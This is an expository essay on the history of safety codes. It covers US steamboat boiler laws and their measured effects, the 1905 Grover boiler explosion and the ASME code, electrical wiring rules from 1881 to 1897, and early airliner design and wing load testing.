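Congress used little of the Institute's advice in its first steamboat law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* of July 1838. A federal judge appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid them $5 for each inspection. An inspector had to certify his "opinion" on whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use". Congress told owners to employ "experienced and skilful engineers" but set up no examination or licence to identify them.

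One specific clause required the master to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, to keep the pressure down, or pay a $200 penalty. Lawmakers evidently knew that boilers tended to explode at landings, but they treated the danger as too much steam. The Senate committee pointed out that if nobody kept pumping water in, an open valve emptied the boiler faster and exposed the flues sooner, so the rule "tends to produce the very effect it was designed to prevent". The boiler's design was settled enough for such a rule, but Congress had misunderstood how the boiler failed.

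The committee found some inspectors had issued certificates without going aboard, on the master's word that everything was in good condition. The law contained no punishment for this, not even dismissal. Inspectors seldom used the hydrostatic test because the law did not require it. The committee wanted Congress to define the inspectors' duties, pay them properly and punish false certificates. The committee still thought the Act had contributed "in some degree" to public safety.

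### What changed in 1852

In August 1852 the U.S. Congress passed a much more exact law for passenger steamers. Inspectors had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test before its first use and once a year afterwards. For high-pressure boilers, the test pressure was one and a half times the working pressure.

Congress set the maximum working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch for a new boiler 42 inches in diameter with quarter-inch plates. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this one's. For a given plate thickness, the pressure a cylinder can withstand is inversely proportional to its diameter, so a 48-inch boiler with the same plates could work at 110 × 42/48, or about 96 pounds, and its test pressure would be about 144 pounds.

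The reference boiler was the ordinary western one. Congress could base a rule for the whole fleet on one set of dimensions because most builders already used them. This gives some support to the view that safety standards should wait for a settled design.

Most of the other rules depended less on the layout. The boat had to have a water supply that kept the level at least four inches above the flues "whether such vessel is in motion or not". This dealt directly with the failure at the dock, and an owner could comply with a doctor pump or any other device that worked. Anyone at fault for letting the water fall to less than three inches above the flues faced a $100 fine, or prison if the boiler exploded. Anyone who deliberately overloaded a safety valve also risked prison, and an inspector could have one valve put beyond the crew's reach.

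Engineers now needed a one-year licence. A board examined their knowledge, experience and habits, and could revoke the licence for negligence. Licensed engineers had to tell inspectors about defects and serious accidents. Congress also appointed nine supervising inspectors, who had to collect evidence on why boilers exploded and what further laws would help. Inspectors now received salaries and could go to prison for knowingly signing a false certificate.

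Congress exempted ferries and tugs, among other vessels. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, an engineer who had campaigned for the Act blamed the exemptions on opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others". He wrote in August 1853 that he knew of no passenger killed on the Mississippi and its tributaries since the Act took effect in January, and that more than 500 people had died there in the same months of 1852. He was not a neutral source, and the improvement over those few months could have been luck.

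### Measuring the effect

Langlois and colleagues had a much longer record. They used estimates that one of them, David Denault, had compiled of explosions, deaths and distance travelled. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. Averaging their yearly rates over several years makes the pattern easier to see:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
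|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–33 | 36 | 391 |
| 1834–38 | 23 | 250 |
| 1839–43 | 10 | 83 |
| 1844–48 | 10 | 76 |
| 1849–52 | 7 | 110 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The count of explosions is more trustworthy than the count of deaths. For the *Moselle* disaster of 1838, *Blood and Steam* (White 2019) gives 81 deaths, the Senate committee gave 120, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. *Invention & Technology* estimates that more than 300 people were aboard and 117 survived, which implies more than 180 deaths. A few large disasters can also account for most of a year's deaths.

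To separate the effect of the 1852 Act from the general trend, Langlois and colleagues fitted this equation to the 36 yearly rates:

ln(explosions per million person-miles) = *a* + *b* × time + *c* × ln(age) + *d* × ln(load) + *e* × law

Age is the average age of the western fleet, a proxy for boiler wear. Load measures how crowded the boats were. The last variable is 0 through 1852 and 1 from 1853 to 1860, so *e* measures any drop that the other variables do not explain.

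They estimated *e* at −1.049. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means multiplying the rate by 2.718^−1.049, or about 0.35. The model therefore gives about 65 percent fewer explosions per person-mile than it would without the drop. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range, computed from their figures, of about 34 to 81 percent. For deaths, the estimate was −1.755, or about 83 percent fewer.

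The time coefficient was −0.176, so explosions per person-mile fell by about 16 percent a year when age and crowding stayed the same. Increased crowding partly offset this fall. Separately, Langlois and colleagues extended the pre-Act trend to 1860. Multiplied by the distance travelled, their projected rates imply about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, while the recorded rates imply 47. The recorded rate was 77 percent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 percent below it in 1860.

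The law variable would also capture the effects of other changes around 1852, such as the spread of doctor pumps and glass water gauges, or the 1849 report publicising the Franklin Institute's findings. Langlois and colleagues therefore tried other dates for the break. Breaks in 1848 and 1850 were not statistically significant, and those in 1854 and 1856 were significant but weaker than the one in 1852. This counts against a sudden improvement before the law, but a device that spread gradually could still explain part of the drop.

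The pump and the law are also only partly competing explanations, because after 1852 an owner without a doctor pump needed a way to feed a stationary boat's boilers, and the pump was the obvious one.

Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the whole relationship between the variables had changed after the Act. They report a test statistic of 5.31, but the figures they give for the calculation yield about 3.9. That is still above the 2.71 needed for significance, though it relies on only nine years of data for the later period. They think the yearly pressure test probably mattered most, but none of these tests can separate its effect from those of the licences, the water rule or the better-paid inspectors, because their equation treats the Act as a single event.

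They found no significant effect for the 1838 Act and did not publish the estimate. The yearly figures make that finding less certain. Owners had until October 1838 to comply, and the rate of explosions then fell by more than half, from about 24 per billion person-miles in 1838 to 10 in 1839. It stayed near that level for most of the next decade. The poor inspections make the Act an unlikely cause, but the disasters of 1838 may have frightened owners into taking more care. The engine was also reaching its settled form at about that time, so people who favor waiting for a settled design could credit the design. Nobody can separate these explanations using a single drop in one fleet's explosion rate.

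### Did the rivers need a law?

The historian John G. Burke argued in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) that owners' self-interest had failed to protect passengers, and that public anger and pressure from scientifically informed people then overcame Congress's reluctance to interfere with private property. Langlois and colleagues quote and criticise his account.

Langlois and colleagues reply that travel was getting safer all along. By their estimates, boiler explosions killed people at about the same rate per mile as cars did for most of the twentieth century, although their car figures are per vehicle-mile. They also suggest the federal government may have done more for safety by funding research and spreading the results than by regulating.

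The record before 1840 supports their claim of steady improvement, but the record of the 1840s supports Burke better. The rate of explosions hardly changed for most of that decade, and deaths per mile were higher in the four years before the Act than in the preceding five. Owners had the same basic engine throughout, and most had no legal duty to use what the Institute had learned.

The figures also give little support to the idea that research did more than regulation. If the widely printed report of 1849 had been enough to make engineers work more safely, the break in 1850 should have been clearer. The research more likely did much of its good through the Act of 1852. By then Congress had put in place the inspection system, equipment standards, qualifications and penalties that the Institute had recommended sixteen years earlier.

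The western engine had largely settled by the time of both laws, so this comparison can't show that a rule works before a design settles. It does show that a settled design is not enough for a rule to work. The 1852 Act had rules aimed at known causes of failure and inspectors with the power to enforce them. Congress had access to much of the same knowledge in 1838 but left most of it out of that year's law, so better knowledge alone does not explain the improvement either.

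### The Evans safety guard

Officials could know why boilers failed and still choose a bad remedy. The 1852 Act required fusible alloy on the flues of high-pressure boilers, which would melt and let steam escape when a boiler got too hot. For this, the Treasury Department, which ran the inspection service, favoured the safety guard that Cadwallader Evans of Pittsburgh had perfected in 1850. Its alloy was meant to react to heat in the boiler and set off a warning without the engineer having to act.

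The guard had scientific support, and some rivermen admired it. The captain who described the *Knoxville* explosion wanted a law requiring every steamboat to carry one, and he offered to stand over boilers fitted with one and challenge anyone to blow them up. By 1855 the Treasury had put guards on hundreds of boats.

Bernhardt finds that the guard apparently did not work well. Government and academic chemists struggled to make an accurate alloy, a difficulty the Franklin Institute's experiments had already indicated. The steamboat engineers called the guards "humbug" and "intolerable nuisances". They also resented a machine that took decisions away from them. Officials wanted it largely for that reason, because they did not trust the engineers to stay alert. The engineers openly rebelled in 1859, and the guard was out of use by the early 1860s.

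French enginemen had objected to the softening discs of 1823 for a similar reason. In both countries, officials understood that overheating was dangerous, but they relied on an alloy that the people running the boiler didn't want. The American water rule was easier to accept because it let owners choose their equipment. Explosions stayed rare between 1853 and 1860 even while engineers were resisting the guard, which suggests that the other parts of the Act were mainly responsible for the low number.

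In 1840 the Senate committee proposed that builders change the pipes between the boilers so that water could not drain out of the higher ones when a boat tilted. Only in July 1866 did the U.S. Congress require new steamers with four or more boilers in a battery to divide the water connections, so that each half worked independently. This construction rule covered one particular layout and did not apply to boats with a single boiler.

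### A crack between two plates

The steamboat laws did not cover boilers in factories. Many factory owners relied on insurers, as some British owners did. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company was founded a year after the 1865 explosion of the steamboat *Sultana*, according to Design World. The New England Historical Society reports that the company's inspectors found thousands of cracks a year and ordered repairs.

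They could not find every crack. At about 7:50 a.m. on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the four-storey building collapsed, and fire trapped people in the wreckage. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. The City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) and the insurer's magazine give this date, while the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) gives 10 March.

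*The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), a report in The Locomotive, describes a boiler that had passed every check. Its makers built it in 1891, and an inspector tested it with water at 150 pounds per square inch before it left the shop. Hartford had insured and inspected it ever since. An inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904 and found no defects. The records show no further use until workers lit the fire on 19 March, the day before the explosion.

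Searchers found the boiler's fusible plug unmelted in the wreckage, which ruled out low water. Massachusetts already required the plug, which would melt if the water fell too far. The fault was apparently in a lap joint, where the edge of one plate overlapped the next and rivets held them together. A crack could start on the hidden face between the plates and run a long way along the joint before it broke through. Until then it didn't leak, and an inspector could not see it from either side.

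Hartford had an interest in saying that its inspector could not have found the crack, but five boiler experts, two of them state inspectors, gave matching evidence at the inquest. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and said that moral responsibility lay with whoever had devised that type of boiler.

A pressure test would probably not have helped. John Bowditch, a curator at the Henry Ford Museum, writes that lap-joint cracks grow slowly as the boiler heats and cools, that most pressure tests miss them, and that a badly run test can make them worse. The yearly test central to the 1852 Act was therefore a weak defence against this failure, even though the boiler was a familiar type.

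### Knowledge or political will?

Engineers had known about the danger of cracks in lap joints for at least seven years before the Grover explosion, but boilers with lap joints remained in use. Bowditch reprinted a December 1897 *American Machinist* article about the cracks, and *The Locomotive* called them "well-known" within weeks of the explosion. After Grover and another factory explosion the following year, Massachusetts adopted boiler rules and had a Board of Boiler Rules to deal with them.

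The *Moselle* explosion had much the same effect in 1838. The House finally acted two years after the Franklin Institute's report on explosions, and Congress used nothing from the disaster that was not already in the report. White argues that the steamboat laws came solely from fear of sudden, random death and not from any new attitude to regulation. "Solely" is too strong, because the Senate had passed its bill before the *Moselle* exploded. *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before Congress passed the second law, although the rates that Langlois and colleagues use imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in the whole year.

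People did learn something from earlier disasters. Boatmen learned from repeated accidents that low water was dangerous, and the *Helen McGregor* explosion led the Treasury to pay for the experiments. But this knowledge came only after many deaths, and lawmakers didn't use it until more people had died.

Some rules required very little knowledge of why boilers failed. In June 1816 a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* exploded during a trial run on the Ohio, the first fatal steamboat explosion in the country. The next year Philadelphia's city council asked a committee what to do about boilers. Invention & Technology reports that the committee could not decide why boilers exploded but still recommended two safety valves, one of them locked, and a strength test like the one for gun barrels. The state legislature ignored the advice.

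The Act that Congress passed 35 years later included both ideas, although it left the locked valve to the inspector's judgement. The design of the western engine had not settled in 1817, but the rules required knowing only that too much pressure can burst a boiler and that people overload valves. Nobody knows how many explosions these rules would have prevented then, because no legislature tried them there. The stoker could not reach the French valve to keep it from sticking, which suggests that even a simple rule would have needed some correction.

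### One code for many kinds of boiler

In 1911 the president of ASME, Edward Meier, proposed a common code for boilers. He also ran a boiler company, and manufacturers that sold in several states had an interest in a single set of rules. Invention & Technology notes that the society had tried to standardise boilers before, with less success. This time it formed a volunteer committee of manufacturers, users, government agencies and other groups. John A. Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules, chaired it.

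ASME published the first edition of its boiler code, dated 1914, in 1915. It covered design, construction, inspection and testing in 114 small pages. High-pressure boilers were about a century old by then, and no single layout had become standard. The Grover boiler had 140 narrow tubes inside a wide shell of water, while Belleville-type boilers held the water inside the tubes.

A code can cover several layouts if its rules apply to the parts and materials they share. A shell with two large flues and a shell with 140 small tubes can both have riveted joints, and a hidden crack can weaken the joint in either, so a rule about the joint doesn't have to specify the number of tubes. The 1852 Act had used a simpler version of this method by requiring inspectors to compare every high-pressure boiler's strength with that of one standard boiler.

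Such a code still needs knowledge of particular failures. According to Bowditch, ASME's code prohibits lap-joint boilers more than 20 years old in high-pressure service because the cracks take so long to grow. This age limit reduces the number of old boilers at risk, but it would not have taken the Grover boiler out of use, which was only 13 years old when it exploded.

ASME says equipment built to its code has an outstanding safety record, but it gives no accident rates with and without the code. Better steel, welding and inspection methods would also have made boilers safer. The code's wide adoption is clearer, since forty-nine American states and all the Canadian provinces have written parts of it into law.

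The committee also issues "code cases", which permit a new material or method of construction before the main rules cover it. Makers do not have to wait for a complete revision, but someone has to examine each proposal. The work has grown accordingly, and by 2001 the code had more than 16,000 pages, each much larger than the 114 pages of the original.

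## Can a code survive a change of design? Electric wiring, 1881 to 1897

The 1852 steamboat Act and the ASME boiler code covered machines that engineers had used for decades. The New York fire insurers who adopted a wiring standard in October 1881 had much less experience to draw on. Two kinds of electric lamp were competing for customers. Thomas Edison did not open his first central power station, on Pearl Street in Manhattan, until 1882, and alternating current arrived in 1886 (Earley, 2021, *125 and Counting*). Yet most of the seven rules of 1881 are recognisable in the national code of 1897, which also covered alternating current, motors and electric streetcars.

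### Two lamps and a promise

In an arc lamp, current jumped a gap between two carbon rods and heated their tips white-hot. The light was strong enough for streets and mills, but the lamp could drop sparks and bits of burning carbon. Arc lamps were usually connected one after another on a single loop of wire, which required a high voltage. An incandescent lamp, which had a thin glowing filament sealed in glass, ran at a low voltage and suited ordinary rooms.

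Edison, who sold incandescent lighting, told the New York Board of Fire Underwriters in a letter of 6 May 1881 that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire" (quoted in O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*). He knew that wires could overheat. Dini's *History of Electrical Wiring* quotes an Edison patent for a covering that would not catch fire if the wire accidentally became red-hot.

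By the end of 1881, an insurer of New England textile mills had reports of electrical fires. *NEC History* reports 23 fires in 65 mills, while Earley says 23 of the 65 mills had fires. Neither account gives the causes. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co blamed its competitors, complaining that the many fires from arc lights had prejudiced insurers against electricity in general. The New York rules therefore came after some accidents, but while the industry was still very small.

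Insurers had help with the rules. An account of Edison's work reposted by Sciensity (2013) says the insurers' experts studied the problem with help from Edison, his associates and rival lighting companies. These people knew the equipment, though each company also had a product to protect. The account says the New York board adopted the rules on 12 January 1882. The surviving text is dated 19 October 1881 and allows for later additions, so the January rules may have been a second version.

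### Seven rules, sixteen years later

Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints the rules of October 1881. The table compares them with the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* of 1897.

| Subject | New York, 1881 | National code, 1897 |
|---|---|---|
| Wire size | 50 percent more conductivity than the lamps need | A maximum current for each size of wire |
| Insulation | A double coat of "some approved material" | Coverings that meet set requirements |
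| Distance between wires | 2½ inches for incandescent lamps, 8 inches for arc lamps | 2½ inches for exposed wires up to 300 volts, 4 inches up to 750, 8 inches above that and for arc-lamp loops |
| Walls and floors | No contact with metal where wires pass through | Tubes of glass, porcelain or similar material around the wires |
| Arc lamps | Glass globes closed at the bottom, and spark arresters near flammable goods | The same, plus wire netting near flammable goods |
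| Chandeliers | Insulate the metal frame like a wire | Insulate the fixture from the gas pipe that supports it |
| Shut-off | At the point where outside current enters a building | A switch and an automatic cut-out near that point |

The first rule gave wires a margin against overheating. A wire with 50 percent more conductivity has two-thirds of the resistance, so the same current produces two-thirds of the heat. By 1897 the code had a table of current limits instead. The smallest wire it allowed for most purposes could carry 12 amperes with rubber insulation or 16 with a weatherproof covering. Rubber had the lower limit because heat slowly spoiled it. The code still recommended about 50 percent spare capacity for wires to motors, since people would inevitably overload the motors. It recommended the same for wires to arc lamps on low-voltage circuits, because the lamps took extra current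 when starting.

Two of the spacing figures also lasted, but in the 1897 code they mostly depended on voltage, whereas in the 1881 rules they had depended on the type of lamp. The 1881 requirement to keep wires eight inches from any metal did not last. In 1897 wires could cross a pipe with one inch of solid insulation in between. The code includes no reason for keeping 2½ inches between low-voltage wires. The distance may have been a good choice, or it may have persisted through lock-in because people already made and installed fittings to suit it.

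The insulation rule of 1881 left inspectors to decide what "approved" meant. Anyone who wanted electric light had to send the insurers at least three feet of the wire, with an electrician's certificate of the current it could carry. The 1897 code specified a test in which rubber insulation, after two weeks in water and three days in lime water, had to show a resistance of one megohm per mile when the tester applied 550 volts for three minutes. This performance rule worked for a wire regardless of what it supplied, although the code also set a minimum thickness for the rubber.

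Although the rule for arc lamps was the most closely tied to a particular device, it was still in force in 1897 because people still used arc lamps. The drafters temporarily exempted one newer type, the "inverted arc" lamp, from needing globes. Otherwise the rule did no harm as other lamps spread, because it did not apply to buildings without arc lamps.

Half of the 1881 shut-off rule required owners to turn off the supply when the lights were not in use. By 1897 that requirement had disappeared for ordinary buildings, though the code kept a similar one for streetcar sheds. The requirement made sense when electricity supplied only lamps, but it would have been a nuisance in a building that also had fans or motors.

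The other half needed correction. William Brophy, a Boston electrical inspector who said he was responsible for the switch rule, told the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896 that his own inspectors had applied the rule literally. He said some switches had ended up in cellars where firemen could not reach them, and Boston had ordered those switches removed. The 1897 code required a switch "in a readily accessible place", as near as possible to where the wires came in.

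### Why the old rules fitted the new current

Direct current flows one way along a wire, while alternating current repeatedly reverses. Both heat the wire according to the same formula:

heat produced per second = (current)² × resistance

The heating depends on the square of the current, so reversing the current makes no difference to the heat. Engineers rate an alternating current by the steady current that would produce the same average heating. An ordinary house wire that can safely carry 12 amperes of direct current can therefore carry 12 amperes of alternating current. Either kind can also spark at a loose joint or leak through damaged insulation into a gas pipe. Spare capacity, insulation, separation and a shut-off protect against these dangers regardless of how the power station works.

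Engineers wanted alternating current because a transformer could change its voltage. A transformer has two coils of wire on an iron core. A changing current in the first coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in the second, so a transformer does not work with steady direct current.

Higher voltage makes it cheaper to send power over a distance. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so delivering 10,000 watts takes 100 amperes at 100 volts but only 10 amperes at 1,000 volts. A tenth of the current produces a hundredth of the heat in the same wire. A company could therefore use thinner wire to cover the distance and lower the voltage with a transformer near the customer.

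### What the new current added

If the insulation between a transformer's coils failed, the high voltage on one side could reach the lamps on the other. Brophy reported that this had killed one person in Boston and another in Winchester, Massachusetts, and he knew of no ready way to test the insulation. The 1897 code barred transformers from buildings other than power stations unless inspectors gave special permission, and it required a locked, fire-resistant enclosure for any allowed inside. But its construction rule for the transformer itself required only a case that would not burn, so the insurers had dealt with fire more thoroughly than with shock.

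Alternating current also heated iron pipes, which direct current did not. Electricians often ran wires through pipes for protection. Brophy had seen two iron pipes become red-hot because each contained only one of the two wires of an alternating circuit. The reversing magnetic field around a single wire heats the iron surrounding it. If both wires run through the same pipe, their fields largely cancel because they carry equal currents in opposite directions.

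For alternating current, the 1897 code therefore required both wires in one pipe. It advised the same arrangement for direct current, so that owners could change to alternating current later without rewiring. The drafters did not know whether or when a particular owner would change.

Other additions depended more on the equipment of the day. The code treated circuits up to 300 volts as low voltage and those from 300 to 3,000 as high. It did not allow primary wires above 3,000 volts to enter or pass over buildings, except power stations, because existing devices gave too little protection if a transformer failed. The 1899 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* raised that limit to 3,500 volts. Delegates at the 1896 conference had also discussed raising the 300-volt limit to accommodate a newer lighting system, but James Ayer of the National Electric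 Light Association, the lighting companies' trade body, thought the switches and fittings then on sale were not good enough.

The seven rules of 1881 did not mention fuses, although, according to Sciensity, several of Edison's earliest lighting inventions were meant to prevent fires from excess current. By 1897 the wires entering a building had to be protected by a fuse or another automatic cut-out, and the fuse could not be rated higher than the wire. Motors needed a switch within sight that showed whether the current was on or off. Power stations had to check their circuits for leaks, at least daily if they had no continuous detector, and keep the results for inspectors.

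The parts of the 1881 code that lasted dealt with heat and contact in general terms, while the new parts mostly dealt with equipment that the 1881 writers had never had to insure. They could not have written the transformer rules in advance, but if they had waited for transformers, electric lighting would have gone five years without rules that turned out to suit both direct and alternating current.

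### From competing codes to one

The National Board of Fire Underwriters adopted the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later. Over the next decade, insurers and lighting companies revised their rules separately. In 1890 they set up a joint bureau, but Brophy complained that its president never called another meeting, which left the lighting companies without a say in later changes.

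Earley counts five incompatible American codes by 1896. The comparison printed for that year's conference also contained five sets of rules, but two were British, so the American total is uncertain. The disagreements were expensive. C. H. Wilmerding, president of the National Electric Light Association, said power companies often had to throw out stock because it no longer met the rules. He did not think anyone could write a rule that would last twenty years, and he wanted a standing committee to keep the code up to date.

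Twenty-three people attended the conference in New York on 18 and 19 March. They handed the drafting to a committee of seven, three of whom represented insurers. The others came from the electrical engineers, street railways, architects and lighting companies. Delegates from manufacturers could take part in future meetings but not vote on rules. According to Earley, the committee's draft then went to 1,200 people in the United States and Europe for comment.

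All nine associations involved had approved the code by 1899. The Associated Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which once had their own rules, were by then advising mill owners to write the national code into every contract for electrical work.

The code had no legal force, though some cities enforced wiring rules by ordinance. Elsewhere insurers could refuse cover, and they were willing to use this power against prominent customers. The *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to William A Anderson* shows that in May 1883 Edison asked an underwriters' board to certify that it knew of no fire caused by his system. The board had a rule against such letters, and Edison accepted the refusal two days later, though he thought the rule should be dropped. In August, after a fire on his premises in New York, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters recommended that every insurer cancel its policies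 there. The board wanted him to put waste in iron boxes and empty them daily. The 1897 code required much the same of power stations, and a change of current was unlikely to make that requirement obsolete.

### Who decides what is approved?

Even with a shared code, someone had to determine whether a particular switch or wire met it. William Merrill, an electrical inspector from Boston, worked on this problem after the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The fair's electrical display had more than 100,000 incandescent lamps on a jute front that frequently caught fire, and Merrill's job was to find solutions. He soon founded Underwriters Laboratories to develop standards and test methods for electrical equipment.

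Testing a product once for everyone was more practical than having each inspector judge a three-foot sample. The 1897 code ended with a list of wires made to meet its insulation standard. By 1899 a separate supplement listed approved fittings, and the insurers revised it every three months. Makers could apply for approval of a new fitting without waiting for a new edition of the code, much as boilermakers later did through ASME's code cases. The arrangement also gave the testers a good deal of power. Merrill sat on the committee that drafted the code, and its rules created demand for the kind of testing his laboratory did.

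The argument over pipes already showed the dangers of requiring particular products. The existing rules called for pipes with an insulating lining. Alfred Stone, an architect, told the conference that this forced builders to choose from two or three patented products and made hidden wiring almost prohibitively expensive. Other delegates thought well-insulated wire in plain iron pipe was enough. One cited the Dakota building in New York, where wires installed in zinc tubes twelve years earlier were still working.

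Merrill answered that a poor method could survive in some buildings by luck. He said the insurers had recorded more burn-outs from current reaching iron pipes and other grounded metal than from any other cause. Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, thought only long experience could settle the matter.

The drafters did not wait for it. The 1897 code allowed plain iron or steel pipes if they were smooth inside, and it required a tougher covering on wires drawn through them. The old construction rule had probably kept out a cheaper method that worked, but it lasted only until its critics and defenders sat on the same committee. This suggests an early rule does less damage when its drafters can change it easily.

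### High voltage and the people who touched it

Edison wanted to limit the technology more drastically. According to Leveson's paper, reprinted by IEEE PSES, he campaigned against high voltage, which he considered complex, unreliable and increasingly dangerous to the public. His companies sold low-voltage direct current, so he also stood to gain.

In 1889 several thousand people in New York witnessed a fatal electrical accident. Edison cited it a few days later in *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* as evidence for his case. But he also described a fault at only 110 volts that had melted wires and paving stones. High voltage makes a shock more likely to kill, but a large current can start a fire even at low voltage. Restricting everyone to Edison's system would have reduced the danger of fatal shocks but left the danger of fire.

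Elihu Thomson, another inventor, agreed that high voltage was dangerous but wanted engineers to build safety devices for it. He expected the companies that developed them first to gain a competitive advantage. The 1897 code came closer to Thomson's approach, since it permitted high voltage under stricter conditions and required a transformer between the most dangerous wires and the customer. A ban would have been simple to write and would have prevented some deaths, but it would also have kept out the system that could carry power cheaply over long distances, because that system depended on the same high voltage that made it dangerous.

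Still, the insurers' code gave limited protection to people who worked with electricity. Power stations distributed current through thick metal strips called bus bars, which were often bare. Brophy wanted high-voltage bus bars covered because Boston's wire department was responsible for preventing deaths as well as fires. Others replied that covering them was inconvenient, and Merrill said 80 percent of the country's plants had bare ones and would be hard to change. The 1897 code allowed bare metal, though it recommended insulated platforms around high-voltage machines whose frames could not be insulated.

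A fuller national code for workers took much longer. The Bureau of Standards' *National Electrical Safety Code* (1916) traces its rules for people working on or near live equipment to August 1914, twenty-five years after the New York accident. The federal bureau and the fire-code committee kept the two codes separate, partly because different officials would enforce them. Engineers at the 1896 conference already knew that bare high-voltage metal could kill, so the delay had little to do with waiting for a settled design. Fire insurers had paid for burned buildings, and their rules reflected those losses.

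There seem to be no figures for fires per wired building in the 1880s, so nobody can say how many fires the New York rules prevented. The long life of the rules shows that people kept finding them usable, but a building wired under them in 1882 may not have been much safer than one wired by a careful electrician without them.

### Did strict rules slow Britain down?

Francis Jones of the Postal Telegraph Company warned the 1896 conference against making wiring too expensive. He said that the rule made by Britain's Board of Trade, the government department that regulated electricity supply, was so conservative that an equally conservative American rule would "stagnate the whole business." Earley quotes the remark without checking it.

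Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer, gave the same meeting figures that allow a partial check. They show how much each set of rules let a fully loaded wire heat up above its surroundings:

| Rules | Permitted rise |
|---|---|
| London Institution of Electrical Engineers, 1888 | 18°F |
| American lighting companies and Factory Mutual insurers | 18°F |
| American National Board of Fire Underwriters | 25°F |
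| British Board of Trade, 1896 | 30°F |

Kennelly set his safety limit at the temperature of the hottest wire that a person could keep hold of, about 122°F. On a summer day of 86°F, that allowed a rise of 36°F. All the rules were therefore cautious, though the Board of Trade's was the least so. Because heating grows roughly with the square of the current, a wire under the 30-degree rule could carry about a quarter more current than under the 18-degree rule. A British installer following the Board's rule could use less copper than an American following either American table.

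This doesn't rule out the earlier British rules as a cause of the stagnation. The Board had issued its new rules only days before the conference, and Jones was talking about stagnation that had already happened. According to Kennelly, many installers complained that the London engineers' 1888 limit made them buy more copper than they needed. But two American codes had adopted the same limit, so it cannot easily explain why Britain moved more slowly than the United States. The critics whom Leveson reports objected mainly to the British insulation rules, which Kennelly's figures don't cover.

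Compliance could also save money. Musgrave Heaphy, who was largely responsible for the Phoenix insurance company's wiring rules, wrote to a lighting manufacturer in 1888. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, he said insurers were charging nothing extra for well-installed electric light, even in buildings that also used gas. He considered badly installed wiring extremely hazardous. Heaphy was defending rules he had helped to write, but owners who could insure electric light at no extra cost had less reason to avoid it.

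The British engineers who replied in the 1890s that Americans had achieved faster growth by accepting more accidents were making a different point. They could be right even if the rules did slow Britain down, because a delay that prevented enough fires and deaths might have been justified. Judging whether it was would take accident rates for both countries and an estimate of how fast British companies would have grown under looser rules, neither of which Jones provided.

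## Which aviation rules came early and which had to wait

The New York wiring rules of 1881 outlasted one large change, from direct to alternating current, but aviation rules had to apply through several. Between 1919 and 1952, airlines went from wooden biplanes to metal monoplanes and then to pressurised jets. During those years governments introduced pilot licences, airworthiness certificates and accident investigations, some of them well before aircraft builders agreed on a layout. Engineers took longer to specify how an aircraft should handle. Regulators tightened the inspection of wooden wings and the fatigue testing of cabins only after fatal crashes.

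### When the airliner settled

Engineers took about twenty years to replace aeroplanes of wood, wire and fabric with all-metal ones. Manufacturers built some 170,000 aeroplanes during the First World War, mostly from fabric-covered wood. Word of successful German experiments with metal spread quickly, but designers adopted it only gradually in the 1920s and 1930s, according to NASA's *A Wartime Necessity* (2024). That account and Jakab's *Wood to Metal* (1999) both consider the change essentially complete by the start of the Second World War in 1939.

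One of those Germans, Hugo Junkers, had built something close to the eventual standard design by 1919. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Airplanes that Transformed Aviation*, his J-13 had a low wing, an enclosed cabin, an all-metal structure and a good deal of streamlining. But other layouts stayed in use for years. Early monoplanes needed so many wires and struts that they had almost as much drag as biplanes, and people doubted their strength. Ford's Trimotor of 1926 was an all-metal monoplane with a high wing, while Fokker sold monoplanes with wooden wings. As late as August 1933, an airline introduced the newest type of propeller on a biplane, the Curtiss Condor.

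By then the biplane was nearly finished as an airliner. The Boeing 247, an all-metal monoplane that many people consider the first modern airliner, had flown that February. The Douglas DC-3 first flew in December 1935 and made up 80 percent of the US airline fleet by 1942, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It is therefore reasonable to say that the airliner's design settled between 1933 and 1936, at least in the United States. An official in 1926 could have inspected a Junkers, a Ford, a Fokker and many biplanes without knowing which design would become standard.

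### Testing a wing with sand

An engineer can test a wing's strength without deciding which wing design is best. The usual measure is the load factor, the load on an aircraft's structure divided by the aircraft's weight. In steady level flight it is 1. In a level turn banked at 60 degrees it is 2, because only half of the lift acts upwards and that half must equal the weight.

When a pilot pulls out of a dive, the wings have to support the aircraft and also push it round a curve. At the bottom of the curve:

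load factor = 1 + *v*² / (*g* × *r*)

Here *v* is the speed, *r* the radius of the curve and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 70 metres per second (about 157 miles an hour) on a curve with a radius of 100 metres, the load factor is 1 + 4,900/981, or about 6.

Suppose a designer wants a 1,000 kg aircraft to survive this. The aircraft weighs about 9,800 newtons, so the lift on its wings will reach about 58,900 newtons, the weight of 6,000 kg. Early builders tested whether wings could bear such loads by fixing them upside down on the ground and loading them with sandbags, spread roughly as the lift would be.

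The wings need less than 6,000 kg of sand because the lift carries their own weight directly. If they account for 150 kg of the aircraft's 1,000 kg, the joints between the wings and the body have to carry only six times the other 850 kg, which is 5,100 kg. The upside-down wings add their own 150 kg to the load on the test stand, so the engineers need 4,950 kg of sand, half on each side.

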